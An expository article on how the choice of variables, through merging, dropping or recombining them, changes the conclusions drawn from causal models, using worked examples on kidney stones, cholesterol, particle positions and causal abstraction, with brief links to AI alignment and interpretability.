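# How the choice of variables changes causal conclusions in AI alignment research

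## Causal models, interventions and the choice of variables

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the quantities in a system depend on one another, which can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. Epidemiologists, economists and philosophers use such models, as do researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers make causal claims when they say that one part of a neural network carries out one step of a calculation, that a reward creates an incentive to deceive, or that a robot's action had a side effect.

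Each of these claims presupposes a variable set, which is a list of quantities and the possible values of each. The same system allows many such sets. For example, a hospital can describe its patients by treatment and outcome, or by treatment, outcome and severity of illness. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, the philosopher Woodward (2015) observes that many methods of causal inference give different conclusions about the same system depending on which variables the researcher uses. Woodward assumes that some choices are better than others. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) give the modeler some freedom to choose the variables, but hold that the world then determines which equations among them are correct.

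### Equations, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise, where "noise" stands for everything relevant that the modeler left out. The University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides, has a small example about a pupil called Joe, with X for the encouragement Joe receives, H for homework done and Y for the exam score:

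- X = U_X
- H = 0.5 X + U_H
- Y = 0.7 X + 0.4 H + U_Y

The three U terms are the noise. The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left, not the other way around. For example, forging a better exam score for Joe would not increase the amount of homework he did last month.

The model's graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Here, the arrows go from encouragement to homework, from encouragement to score, and from homework to score. Unlike the equations, the graph doesn't show how strong each dependence is or what form it takes.

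An intervention, written do(H = 2), sets homework to 2 from outside. It replaces the equation for H with H = 2 and leaves every other equation unchanged, which removes the arrow into H from the graph. The intervention can therefore affect the exam score but not encouragement. A teacher can learn something about how much encouragement a pupil gets by observing that the pupil did a lot of homework, but not by forcing the pupil to do it. Randomized trials are meant to intervene in this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. When a coin flip decides who takes a drug, education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

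A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose Joe had an encouragement level of 0.5, did 1 unit of homework and scored 1.5. What would his score have been if he had done twice the homework? The calculation has three steps.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. U_X is 0.5. U_H is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. U_Y is 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. These numbers hold whatever is peculiar to Joe.
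2. Intervene: replace the equation for H with H = 2.
3. Recompute the score with Joe's own noise: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

The answer is a single number because the observations fully determine the noise. Often they do not, and then even perfect data about the effects of interventions can be insufficient to answer a counterfactual question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer, in a population where 11% of exposed people and 6% of unexposed people develop it. If 6% of people get cancer regardless and another 5% get it only if exposed, the probability that Ted would have avoided cancer without the exposure is 5/11, or about 45%. But the same figures also fit a population in which nobody gets cancer regardless, 11% get it only if exposed and a different 6% get it only if not exposed. The probability is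 then 100%. Distinguishing between the two cases requires knowing the equations, including their noise.

Researchers usually start with data rather than the equations, and they use two assumptions to connect the data to a graph. The causal Markov assumption is that, given the values of its direct causes, each variable is statistically independent of everything it does not affect, provided that the variable set leaves out no common cause. The causal faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independencies beyond those the Markov assumption implies.

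Joe's exam can show how faithfulness fails. If the 0.7 is changed to −0.2, encouragement directly lowers the score a little (perhaps by making pupils nervous), but still raises it by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through homework. The two effects cancel exactly, so there is no association between encouragement and score in the data, even though encouragement affects the score by both routes. Almost no choices of coefficients in a linear model produce such an exact cancellation, which is the usual defense of the faithfulness assumption.

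The Markov assumption can fail solely because of how a system is described. If a researcher describes three unrelated quantities, A, B and C, by the sums A + B and B + C, the sums will be correlated because both contain B, though neither causes the other. Coarse measurement can also make the assumption fail. If two symptoms share a cause that comes in many degrees, and a researcher records the cause only as "high" or "low", the symptoms will usually stay correlated among patients with the same recorded value. Someone who infers causes from correlations will then infer an arrow or a hidden cause that does not exist. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, warn of such mistakes when researchers apply standard causal search methods to ill-defined variables.

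### Three ways to change a variable set

A modeler can add a variable or drop one. If nobody records homework, the model of Joe's exam shrinks to encouragement and score.

A modeler can also merge several variables, or several values of one variable, into something coarser, or split a coarse variable up. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a stuck front door that opens with a solid push but not with an ordinary one. A variable with two values, "solid push" and "no solid push", is enough to explain whether the door opens. If the house also has an alarm that goes off at any push, "no solid push" covers both an ordinary push, which sets off the alarm, and no push, which doesn't. Setting the variable to "no solid push" is then an ambiguous intervention until the modeler splits that value in two.

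Finally, a modeler can recombine variables. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes replaces a person's height and weight with height plus weight and height minus weight. No information is lost, since the old pair can be computed from the new one, but changing the sum while holding the difference fixed means changing both height and weight.

The consequences of dropping a variable are the most familiar, and the standard example is a comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. One group of 350 patients had open surgery (treatment A), and another group of 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. Nickerson and Brown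 (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, set out the results by stone size. The last row of the table applies a correction to their counts.

| | Treatment A (open surgery) | Treatment B (puncture) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81/87 (93%) | 234/270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192/263 (73%) | 55/80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273/350 (78%) | 289/350 (83%) |
| All patients, same mix of stones for both treatments | 83% | 78% |

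Treatment A does better than treatment B on both small and large stones but worse overall. This happens because three quarters of the patients in group A had large stones, which are harder to treat by either method, while more than three quarters of those in group B had small ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Stone size is a confounder because it influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (Lu, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to weight the success rates by the mix of stones among all the patients instead of the mix within each treatment group. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. The adjusted success rate is therefore 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or about 83%, for treatment A, and 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69%, or about 78%, for treatment B. The raw rates were the reverse, about 78% for A and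 83% for B. The adjusted rates estimate P(success | do(treatment)), the success rate if doctors gave everyone the same treatment. They are correct only if nothing besides stone size affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

Sometimes the overall figure is a better guide than the finer breakdown. Lu compares the kidney stone example with one about a drug that lowers blood pressure. Because the drug has a side effect, patients who took it do worse than those who did not, both among patients with high blood pressure and among patients with low blood pressure. Overall, though, patients who took it do better, because it moves people from the high group into the low one. The overall figure is the right guide here because blood pressure lies on the path from the drug to recovery, so comparing only patients with equal pressure hides this benefit. The numbers follow the same pattern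 as in the kidney stone example, but one arrow in the causal diagram points the other way, and its direction cannot be read from the table.

### Error, relativity and conflict

When two variable sets lead to different conclusions, it matters a good deal what sort of disagreement it is.

The kidney stone example involves an error that more variables would correct. A model containing only treatment and success, with independent noise, implies that doctors would cure more people by switching everyone from A to B. This prediction is false, and a randomized trial would show that even if nobody measured the stones. Adding stone size, with its arrows in the right direction, fixes the model. A smaller fix is to keep the two variables and mark a missing common cause between them with a double-headed arrow. The model then no longer equates the raw difference in success rates with the effect of treatment.

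Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the model, but this dependence is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a direct cause as one whose influence does not pass through any other variable in the set. On a gas grill, the knob controls the gas level, and the gas level controls the flame. The knob is therefore an indirect cause of the flame if the model includes the gas level, and a direct cause if it doesn't. The two models don't conflict, because turning the knob has the same result in both. The size of a direct effect can also change without any conflict. In a model that includes homework, a unit of encouragement directly adds 0.7 to Joe's score. If homework is left out, the direct effect becomes 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9, because it now includes the influence that passes through homework. Both numbers are correct, since 0.7 is the effect when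 homework is held fixed and 0.9 is the effect when homework is free to respond.

A conflict between causal verdicts is harder to dismiss when the two descriptions behind them are equally accurate, meaning that they agree on the result of every experiment both can express. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an example that comes close to this. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The question is whether Billy's throw was a cause of the shattering. Under the simplest test, a throw is a cause only if the bottle would have survived without it. By that test even Suzy's throw was not a cause, since Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore use a looser definition, under which a throw can count as a cause if the shattering depends on it under some suitable contingency, such as the other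 child not throwing.

Suppose the model has variables for whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters, which it does if either of them throws. The two throws play identical roles in the equations, so both count as causes. A second model adds two variables for whether each child's rock hits the intact bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. Suzy's throw is still a cause, but Billy's no longer is, because the definition also requires the shattering to persist when the variables along the path from the throw to the bottle keep their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit, so if Suzy's throw is removed and "Billy's rock hits" is held at no, the bottle does not shatter even though Billy throws.

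The two models predict the same outcome for the bottle under every combination of throws, so no experiment on the throws alone can favor one over the other. They differ, however, on whether Billy's throw was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer the larger model because the smaller one cannot distinguish this story from one in which both rocks land together. That seems right, and it makes the example somewhat more like a correctable error, since a slow-motion film would show whether the rocks landed together. But one can always add more variables, and the verdict might change again. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a series of ever larger models in which the verdict keeps alternating, and propose that a verdict deserves some trust if it eventually stops changing as variables are added. When they wrote, finding general conditions under which verdicts stay stable was an open problem.

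When one set of variables is a recombination of another, both sets contain the same information. Spirtes shows that an action that changes a single variable in one set may change two in the other. The question "what happens if only this changes?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies which set is in use, and there is no missing variable to measure that would settle it.

Doctors treating kidney stones knew that stones vary in size, but alignment researchers often don't know what the candidate variables are. A neural network comes as a very long list of numbers, and anyone who claims that it represents some fact has to decide which groups or combinations of those numbers to treat as one variable. Spirtes raises the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers cluster thousands of tiny regions into larger ones and may mix regions that do different things. Reward designers likewise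 have to choose which features of a situation the reward depends on, and anyone measuring an AI system's side effects has to choose which parts of the world to count. A poor choice can go undetected in every experiment that the chosen variables allow.

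## Merging variables and ambiguous interventions

Merging variables simplifies a causal model, but it can leave an intervention without a definite effect. The standard example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines work through this example with invented numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*.

### Two ways to reach the same total

In the example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. HDL also causes an unrelated illness, Disease 1. Each is either high or low, and the two are independent. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL is high in 40%. Total cholesterol is Low if both are low, Medium if exactly one is high, and High if both are high. The column headed "only the total matters" is for a variant of the example, which is discussed below.

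| HDL | LDL | Share of people | Total | Heart disease risk, HDL protects | Heart disease risk, only the total matters | Disease 1 risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 48% | Low | .4 | .1 | .2 |
| high | low | 12% | Medium | .1 | .3 | .9 |
| low | high | 32% | Medium | .8 | .3 | .2 |
| high | high | 8% | High | .3 | .8 | .9 |

When HDL protects, the rate of heart disease in the whole population is .48 × .4 + .12 × .1 + .32 × .8 + .08 × .3 = .484. Among people with a Medium total, it is (.012 + .256)/.44 = .609. This rate is higher because nearly three quarters of those people have high LDL rather than high HDL.

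Suppose doctors set everyone's total to Medium. If they do it by making HDL high and LDL low, the risk of heart disease becomes .1. If they make LDL high and HDL low, it becomes .8. Neither figure is .609, and they fall on opposite sides of the population rate. The intervention do(total = Medium) is therefore ambiguous. Low and High can each be reached in only one way, so setting the total to either has a definite result, .4 for Low and .3 for High. Even so, raising the total from Low to Medium either cuts the risk from .4 to .1 or doubles it to .8, depending on which method they use.

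A randomized trial would not reveal this, because randomizing removes confounding and the problem here lies in the treatment itself. In a trial of a drug that leaves patients with high HDL and low LDL, the measured risk will be .1. With a drug that does the opposite, it will be .8. If four sevenths of the patients get the HDL drug and the rest get the LDL drug, it will be .4, the same as for a Low total, and the researchers will conclude that moving from Low to Medium makes no difference. Each trial yields one number, and its data don't show that another way of reaching Medium would have yielded a different one. Spirtes and Scheines call such an answer misleading. They suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects, averaging over it with prior probabilities, or answering "can't tell".

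Something like this seems to have happened in medicine. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that experiments with different diets led to opposite conclusions about total cholesterol and heart disease. They attribute the contradiction to merging different kinds of cholesterol into one variable.

Comparing a trial with a survey of the same population can sometimes expose the ambiguity. In the example, 26.8% of people have both a Medium total and heart disease. If setting the total to Medium were a single well-defined intervention, it would change nothing for people already at Medium, so at least 26.8% of the population would still have heart disease afterwards. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 82.8%, so a trial result of 10% would contradict the assumption of a single intervention, but a result of 80% would be consistent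 with it.

### Sound for one effect, unsound for another

In Spirtes and Scheines's variant, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a risk of .1 at Low, .3 at Medium and .8 at High. Both ways of reaching Medium give a risk of .3, so the intervention has an unambiguous effect on heart disease. Its effect on Disease 1 remains ambiguous, since the risk is .9 if doctors reach Medium through HDL and .2 if they reach it through LDL. Whether total cholesterol is a suitable causal variable therefore depends on which effect the researcher is studying.

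Researchers who cannot measure HDL and LDL separately may still find evidence of them in other data. When HDL protects against heart disease, Disease 1 indicates high HDL and so a lower risk of heart disease. Among people with a Medium total, 36% of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, against 77% of those without it. When only the total matters, both figures are 30%, because heart disease is then independent of Disease 1 given the total. Spirtes and Scheines show that a search procedure can use this independence to conclude that the observed rates at each total are also the effects of setting it, even if the procedure allows for ambiguous interventions. Without the independence, the procedure returns "can't tell", because a hidden common cause could produce the same dependence.

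A procedure that assumes all interventions are unambiguous leads to the worse mistake of concluding that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1, even though raising the total from Low to Medium by raising HDL increases the risk from .2 to .9.

The merge is sound for heart disease only because two risks that could have differed are both exactly .3. The faithfulness assumption rules out such coincidences. Taken literally, it implies that setting the total is always ambiguous for heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it. An exact match is plausible when there is a reason for it, as with a bridge that responds only to the total weight on it. Without such a reason, a researcher should expect a merged variable to be at least slightly ambiguous.

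### Intervening and coarsening in either order

Rubenstein and colleagues turn the idea of a sound merge into a general test, which they call an exact transformation. It relates a detailed causal model to a coarser one by means of two functions. The function τ (tau) turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, such as "HDL high, LDL low" into "total Medium". The function ω (omega) turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one, and every allowed coarse intervention must come from at least one detailed intervention. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed detailed intervention i,

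τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i)).

A researcher can intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the resulting probabilities, or coarsen the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. The results must be the same. In the words of *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), "interventions and transformations commute".

Rubenstein and colleagues also require interventions to keep their order in the coarse model. If one intervention extends another by setting further variables, its coarse version must extend the other's coarse version. Otherwise, a doctor could add a second step to a treatment in the detailed model even though the two steps contradict each other in the coarse model.

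When HDL protects, the test fails:

- Intervene, then coarsen: making HDL high and LDL low gives a Medium total and a risk of .1. Making HDL low and LDL high gives a Medium total and a risk of .8.
- Coarsen, then intervene: both actions become do(total = Medium), to which the coarse model assigns a single risk.

The test fails when the coarse model would have to assign a single risk equal to both .1 and .8. When only the total matters, the model can assign a risk of .3, and the test succeeds. The test fails again if the coarse model also includes Disease 1, because the risk of Disease 1 would have to be both .9 and .2.

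Leaving Disease 1 out is legitimate. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping a variable that affects nothing else in the model always gives an exact transformation. Dropping a variable that nobody intervenes on also gives one, if the coarse model allows correlated noise. This is why the kidney stone model could omit stone size as long as it marked a missing common cause.

Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give a version with equations. Let disease be D = H − L + noise, and merge H and L into T = H + L. Setting H = 3 and L = 1 gives a disease level of 2 plus noise, while H = 1 and L = 3 gives −2 plus noise, although T is 4 both times. If the equation is D = H + L + noise instead, both settings give 4 plus noise and T is a sound variable. A similar rule covers averages in linear models where n causes influence m effects. If a unit of any cause adds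 the same total amount, a, to the effects, then the averages obey a causal equation in which the mean effect equals (an/m) times the mean cause, plus noise.

### Why the test needs tightening

The test's result depends heavily on which interventions the researcher allows. If doctors reach a Medium total only through LDL, a coarse model with a risk of .8 passes. That is reasonable if the researcher states this restriction, because the claim is then about one method of treatment.

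*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that this freedom can hide more serious disagreements. In one of its models, X₁ determines X₂, and the only allowed interventions set X₁. In another, neither variable affects the other, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Setting X₁ to 1 in the first model has the same result as setting both variables to 1 in the second. Each model is therefore an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

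Beckers and Halpern's stricter relation, τ-abstraction, has three requirements:

- Every state of the coarse model must correspond to some state of the detailed one.
- The researcher may not choose ω freely, because τ determines it. To translate an intervention, one takes all the detailed states compatible with it and coarsens them. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some coarse intervention, that is the translation. If not, there is none, and the intervention is not allowed.
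- Intervening then coarsening must agree with coarsening then intervening for every setting of the noise, and not only in overall probabilities.

Under the rule for translating interventions, making HDL high has no translation by itself, since the total could still be either Medium or High. The requirement about noise can fail even when the population rates match. In the variant where only the total matters, 30% of people get heart disease whichever way doctors reach Medium, but these could be different people, with some harmed only by one method and some only by the other. The population figures would then pass the test for an exact transformation, but the coarse model would not be a τ-abstraction, because it would not determine what would have happened to a particular patient at a Medium total. The case of Ted and the asbestos showed the same gap between population rates and individual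 counterfactuals. Spirtes and Scheines's numbers do not determine whether the two methods harm the same people.

A constructive abstraction is a τ-abstraction that meets two more conditions. Each coarse variable must summarize its own separate group of detailed variables, though one further group may be dropped, and every intervention on the coarse variables must be possible. Total cholesterol and heart disease satisfy both conditions if only the total matters and the same people fall ill either way. Beckers and Halpern describe a picture of 100 × 100 pixels that doesn't satisfy them. The coarse variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Because the halves overlap, the two counts can't be set independently. Blackening the whole upper half, for example, puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. They expect constructive abstractions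 to be the most common kind in practice.

### When the match is only approximate

Most useful merges are approximate because exact matches are rare. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the distance between the result of intervening and then coarsening and the result of coarsening and then intervening. In its basic definition, the error of a coarse model is the largest such distance over all allowed interventions and all settings of the noise. An error of zero means the coarse model is a τ-abstraction.

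For probabilistic models, they average the error over the noise but still take the worst intervention. Suppose the distance between two outcomes is the difference in the risk of heart disease. If HDL protects against heart disease, the best single risk estimate for Medium total cholesterol is .45, halfway between .1 and .8. That estimate can be off by 35 percentage points, which makes the model of little use to a doctor.

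The worst case can also be too pessimistic. Someone who sets a room to 70°F could in principle superheat one corner and freeze the rest, but a heater with a fan will not do that. Beckers and colleagues let the researcher specify how likely each method is. If 90% of treatments reach Medium through LDL and 10% through HDL, a coarse model that predicts a risk of .8 has an average error of only .07. But the model is badly wrong for patients treated through HDL, and the average no longer applies if a new drug changes the mix.

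The choice of distance also matters, and Beckers and colleagues leave it to the researcher. A distance that gives no weight to a variable ignores every error about it. A claim that one model approximates another therefore means little without the distance used and the range of interventions considered. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes how researchers now apply these definitions to neural networks, where claims of approximation need the same details.

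### Learning which states to merge

The methods so far check a merge that someone has already proposed. Researchers can also start from the effects and work out which states to merge. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) does this for images that influence some behavior. Two images belong to the same causal class if changing the picture to either one, with everything else left as it was, gives the behavior the same probability. The merged variable records which class an image belongs to. It cannot be ambiguous for that behavior, because all images in a class have the same effect on it by construction.

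The cholesterol table is a small test of the method. When HDL protects, the four combinations of HDL and LDL have four different risks of heart disease, so the method merges none of them. When only total cholesterol matters, the risks are .1, .3, .3 and .8, and the method produces three classes, which are Low, Medium and High. For Disease 1, it produces two classes, one for each level of HDL.

Finding the classes takes experiments, but there are far too many possible images to test them all. Chalupka and colleagues reduce the work by first grouping images by how well they predict the behavior. In their example, horizontal bars make the behavior more likely. A hidden factor produces both vertical bars and the behavior, so vertical bars also predict it, but adding one to an image doesn't affect the behavior. Grouping by prediction gives four classes of image (no bars, horizontal bars only,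 vertical bars only, and both), while grouping by effect gives two, with and without horizontal bars.

They prove in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that, in almost all models, grouping by effect can merge predictive classes but never splits one. So one experiment per predictive class is enough, which means four in the example. The exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences, much as violations of faithfulness do.

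Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extend the method to cases where the effect also consists of many detailed measurements. They merge two outcomes if they are equally likely after every intervention on the cause. They tested this on 10,000 images and a simulated population of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability .8. The other half fired in a rhythm of their own about half the time, whatever the image.

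Sorting the recordings by appearance would have split them according to this irrelevant rhythm. The algorithm instead sorted them by their probabilities under intervention and recovered the four kinds of cause and four kinds of effect that the researchers had built in. This case was easy because the researchers had chosen images that contained the relevant features in equal numbers. The algorithm also merges groups whose effects are similar but not identical, so with real data the result is an approximate abstraction. Beckers and colleagues report an example in which the method grouped patterns of wind and sea surface temperature over the Pacific. One of the learned temperature states corresponded to El Niño, but the coarse model's predictions were not exact.

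### The dispute over well-defined interventions

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) reviews a related dispute among epidemiologists about which variables can be causes at all. The usual example is obesity. Hernán and Taubman argue that lowering obesity through exercise and lowering it through diet would lead to different death rates, so an intervention on obesity is not well defined. They require consistency, meaning that every way of setting a variable to a given value must lead to the same distribution of outcomes. Dong attributes a weaker version of this requirement to VanderWeele, in which the distributions need only be sufficiently alike.

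Suppose two trials achieve the same weight loss, one through exercise and one through diet, and fewer people die in the exercise trial. Under the consistency requirement, a researcher can draw conclusions about exercise and about diet, but not about obesity. Hernán and Taubman think policy research may do better to study such behaviors anyway. Holland goes further and counts only treatments as causes, which excludes every attribute of a person. Dong finds this too restrictive, since scientists routinely and successfully study the effects of attributes such as mass and chemical composition.

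Pearl takes the opposite view, that the effect of obesity is whatever would follow from an ideal intervention that changed obesity and nothing else. On this view, real programs are imperfect versions of that intervention, and their differing results do not show that the effect is undefined. A researcher can then make a claim about the effect of obesity itself, if the data and background knowledge are good enough to estimate it.

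Dong's own position depends on why the trials disagree. Exercise might prevent deaths by a path that does not go through obesity, for example by strengthening the heart. It would then be a fat-handed intervention, meaning one that changes something besides its target. Obesity could still have one consistent effect, and a researcher who measured the other path could adjust for it by adding the missing variable to the model. But even an ideal intervention on total cholesterol is ambiguous. Adjusting for HDL does not help, because changing the total while holding HDL fixed is just changing LDL. The remedy for an ambiguous merge is to split the merged variable, though Dong would keep one whose ambiguity is small if it is easier to measure or supports more general claims.

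The cholesterol example is a problem for Pearl's position because do(total = Medium) has no single result for the trials to approximate. Appealing to an ideal intervention resolves the ambiguity only if the variable is already suitable. Dong's distinction addresses this problem, but applying it requires knowledge of mechanisms. Whether obesity has a consistent effect depends on how fat tissue causes disease, which physiologists are still investigating and which, Dong notes, Hernán and Taubman do not discuss. Different death rates in two trials don't show whether exercise has a side effect or "obesity" groups together conditions with different effects. A researcher with no other evidence can report only what exercise did and what diet did.

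## Describing one system with two different sets of variables

A researcher can fix a bad merge by splitting the merged variable. But when two sets of variables are recombinations of each other, neither omits information that the other contains, so researchers need another reason to choose between them.

### Two particles

Spirtes shows this with pairs of particles on a line. A particle stays where it is unless someone moves it, and the two particles in a pair do not affect each other. Across a large population of pairs, the positions P₁ and P₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Spirtes also describes the same pairs using two combinations of the positions, Q₁ and Q₂. In the table, [t] marks the value at time t.

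| | Positions | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | P₁ = (2Q₁ − Q₂)/3, P₂ = (2Q₂ − Q₁)/3 | Q₁ = 2P₁ + P₂, Q₂ = P₁ + 2P₂ |
| Equations | P₁[t] = P₁[t−1], P₂[t] = P₂[t−1] | Q₁[t] = Q₁[t−1], Q₂[t] = Q₂[t−1] |
| Graph | P₁[0] → P₁[1] → …, P₂[0] → P₂[1] → … | Q₁[0] → Q₁[1] → …, Q₂[0] → Q₂[1] → … |
| Variance | 1 each | 5 each |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the first particle is at 2 and the second at 3, so Q₁ is 7 and Q₂ is 8. Someone moves the first particle to 0 and leaves the second alone. This changes one of the two position variables but both mixture variables, since Q₁ falls to 3 and Q₂ to 6.

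Changing only one of the Q variables can likewise move both particles. Lowering Q₁ from 7 to 4 while leaving Q₂ at 8 puts the first particle at 0, as before, but also moves the second from 3 to 4. Each action is a single-variable intervention in one description and a two-variable intervention in the other. The equations have the same form in both descriptions, so they give no reason to prefer either one.

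What it means to change one variable and nothing else depends on which other variables are in the set. Spirtes gives an example with two unconnected binary variables, which could be the settings of two light switches. A third variable records whether the switches differ. Suppose both switches are up, and someone is told to make them differ while changing nothing else. If the only other variable in the set is the first switch's setting, they have to flip the second switch, and vice versa.

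Like the overlapping sums A + B and B + C, the mixtures violate the causal Markov assumption, because they are correlated without a causal link or a hidden common cause. The positions are not common causes of the mixtures, because in Spirtes's models causes come before their effects, and the mixtures at any moment are just another description of the positions at that moment.

Spirtes proposes joining the mixtures with a double-headed arrow and letting that arrow also mean that two variables are mixtures of the same things. The Markov assumption then holds again, at least for linear models with normally distributed noise, but it is much weaker. A correlation between two variables no longer implies that either one causes the other or something else causes both.

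### The same change in linear models

The particles do not influence each other. Spirtes also considers a case with real influence, in which a variable S affects a variable T:

- S[t] = e_S
- T[t] = 3 S[t−1] + e_T

The noise terms e_S and e_T are independent and stay constant over time, so the system settles within two steps. Mixing the variables by the same recipe as before, with Q₁ = 2S + T and Q₂ = S + 2T, gives

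- Q₁[t] = 2 Q₁[t−1] − Q₂[t−1] + (2e_S + e_T)
- Q₂[t] = 4 Q₁[t−1] − 2 Q₂[t−1] + (e_S + 2e_T)

Instead of a single arrow from S to T, the system now has arrows from Q₁ and Q₂ to themselves and to each other, and the noise terms are correlated. Once the system settles, the equations reduce to Q₁ = Q₂ − (2e_S + e_T) and Q₂ = (4/3)Q₁ + (e_S + 2e_T)/3, which form a loop.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear models in general. The title refers to a puzzle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman about "grue", an artificial color that combines green and blue. Write the model as x[t] = B x[t−1] + e, where x is the list of variables and the entry of B in row i and column j is the strength of the direct influence of variable j on variable i. Let y = Mx be the new variables, where M is any invertible matrix. Then

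y[t] = M x[t] = M B x[t−1] + M e = (M B M⁻¹) y[t−1] + M e.

The new coefficient matrix is therefore M B M⁻¹. For S and T, the rows of B are (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the rows of M are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The product has rows (2, −1) and (4, −2), which are the coefficients above. B and M B M⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, which determine whether disturbances die away or grow, so a system that settles in one description also settles in the other. Eberhardt's analysis assumes that the noise stays constant while the system settles. He leaves open whether the result also holds for models with fresh noise at every step.

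A researcher who starts from the mixtures has a harder job, because recombining the variables of a very simple system can easily produce a graph with both correlated noise and loops. When Spirtes wrote, there were provably reliable methods for inferring graphs with one or the other, but none for graphs with both.

### What interventions and simplicity can settle

Experiments don't settle the choice between the two sets, because both descriptions predict the same result for any fully specified action on the particles. An action such as "put the first at 0 and the second at 4" can be translated into mixtures. The descriptions differ only in which actions count as changing one variable.

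One reason to prefer the positions is physical. Changing Q₁ alone requires moving both particles at once, by amounts that cancel in Q₂. If the particles are far apart, coordinating the moves without prior arrangement would require a signal faster than light. Spirtes grants that this may make the positions the right variables in this example, but doubts that the argument carries over to the sciences that need causal inference. Nobody knows in advance whether a law, a drug or a therapy changes exactly one variable, and a drug could well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds. Inflation and GDP also do not occupy separate regions of space. The argument gives little reason to prefer individual activations in a neural network, since software can overwrite any combination of them as easily as a single one.

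One could also require that a system settle down again after every single-variable intervention. This rules out the mixtures of S and T. If someone changes Q₁ and then holds it fixed, Q₂ depends on −2 times its own previous value, so its swings double at every step, whereas the system settles if they hold S or T fixed. But a milder mixture, with S + 0.1T and T as the variables, also meets the requirement, because the coefficients of self-influence are only 0.3 and −0.3. Eberhardt assumes for the sake of argument that the system settles after every intervention, since an approach that cannot identify the variables even then has no hope of doing so when the system sometimes fails to settle.

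A preference for simple models favors S and T, which need one arrow and independent noise, over a loop with correlated noise. It also favors the particles' positions over Q₁ and Q₂, which need a double-headed arrow. But it doesn't favor the positions over their sum and difference, because P₁ + P₂ and P₁ − P₂ are also independent and each keeps its value over time. Spirtes notes that in linear models with normally distributed noise, infinitely many variable sets satisfy the Markov assumption.

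A choice of variables can also make a model too simple. Once S and T have settled, T − 3S equals e_T, which is independent of S and doesn't change when someone sets S. A model of the settled values of S and T − 3S therefore needs no arrows. It makes correct predictions, but the influence of S on T now appears only in the definition of the variable T − 3S.

### Hall's example

So far the two descriptions have differed about actions, but they can also differ about what caused a particular event. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2018) presents a simplified version of an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. Four variables, A, B, D and E, each take the value 0 or 1, with B = A and E = D. In this example A and D are both 1, so B and E are also 1. D = 1 is a cause of E = 1 but not of B = 1, because B would have been 1 whatever D was.

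We can now replace A with X, which is 1 if A and D agree and 0 if they don't. This loses no information, because A is 1 exactly when X equals D. The equation for B becomes "B = 1 if X = D, and otherwise 0". In this case, X and D are both 1. If D had been 0 and X had still been 1, B would have been 0. D = 1 is therefore a cause of B = 1 even by the simplest test, without special contingencies.

The reversal occurs because the two models hold different variables fixed. If D had been 0, A would have stayed the same in the first model, but in the second, whether A and D agree would have stayed the same. Changing D in the second model therefore requires changing A, which changes B.

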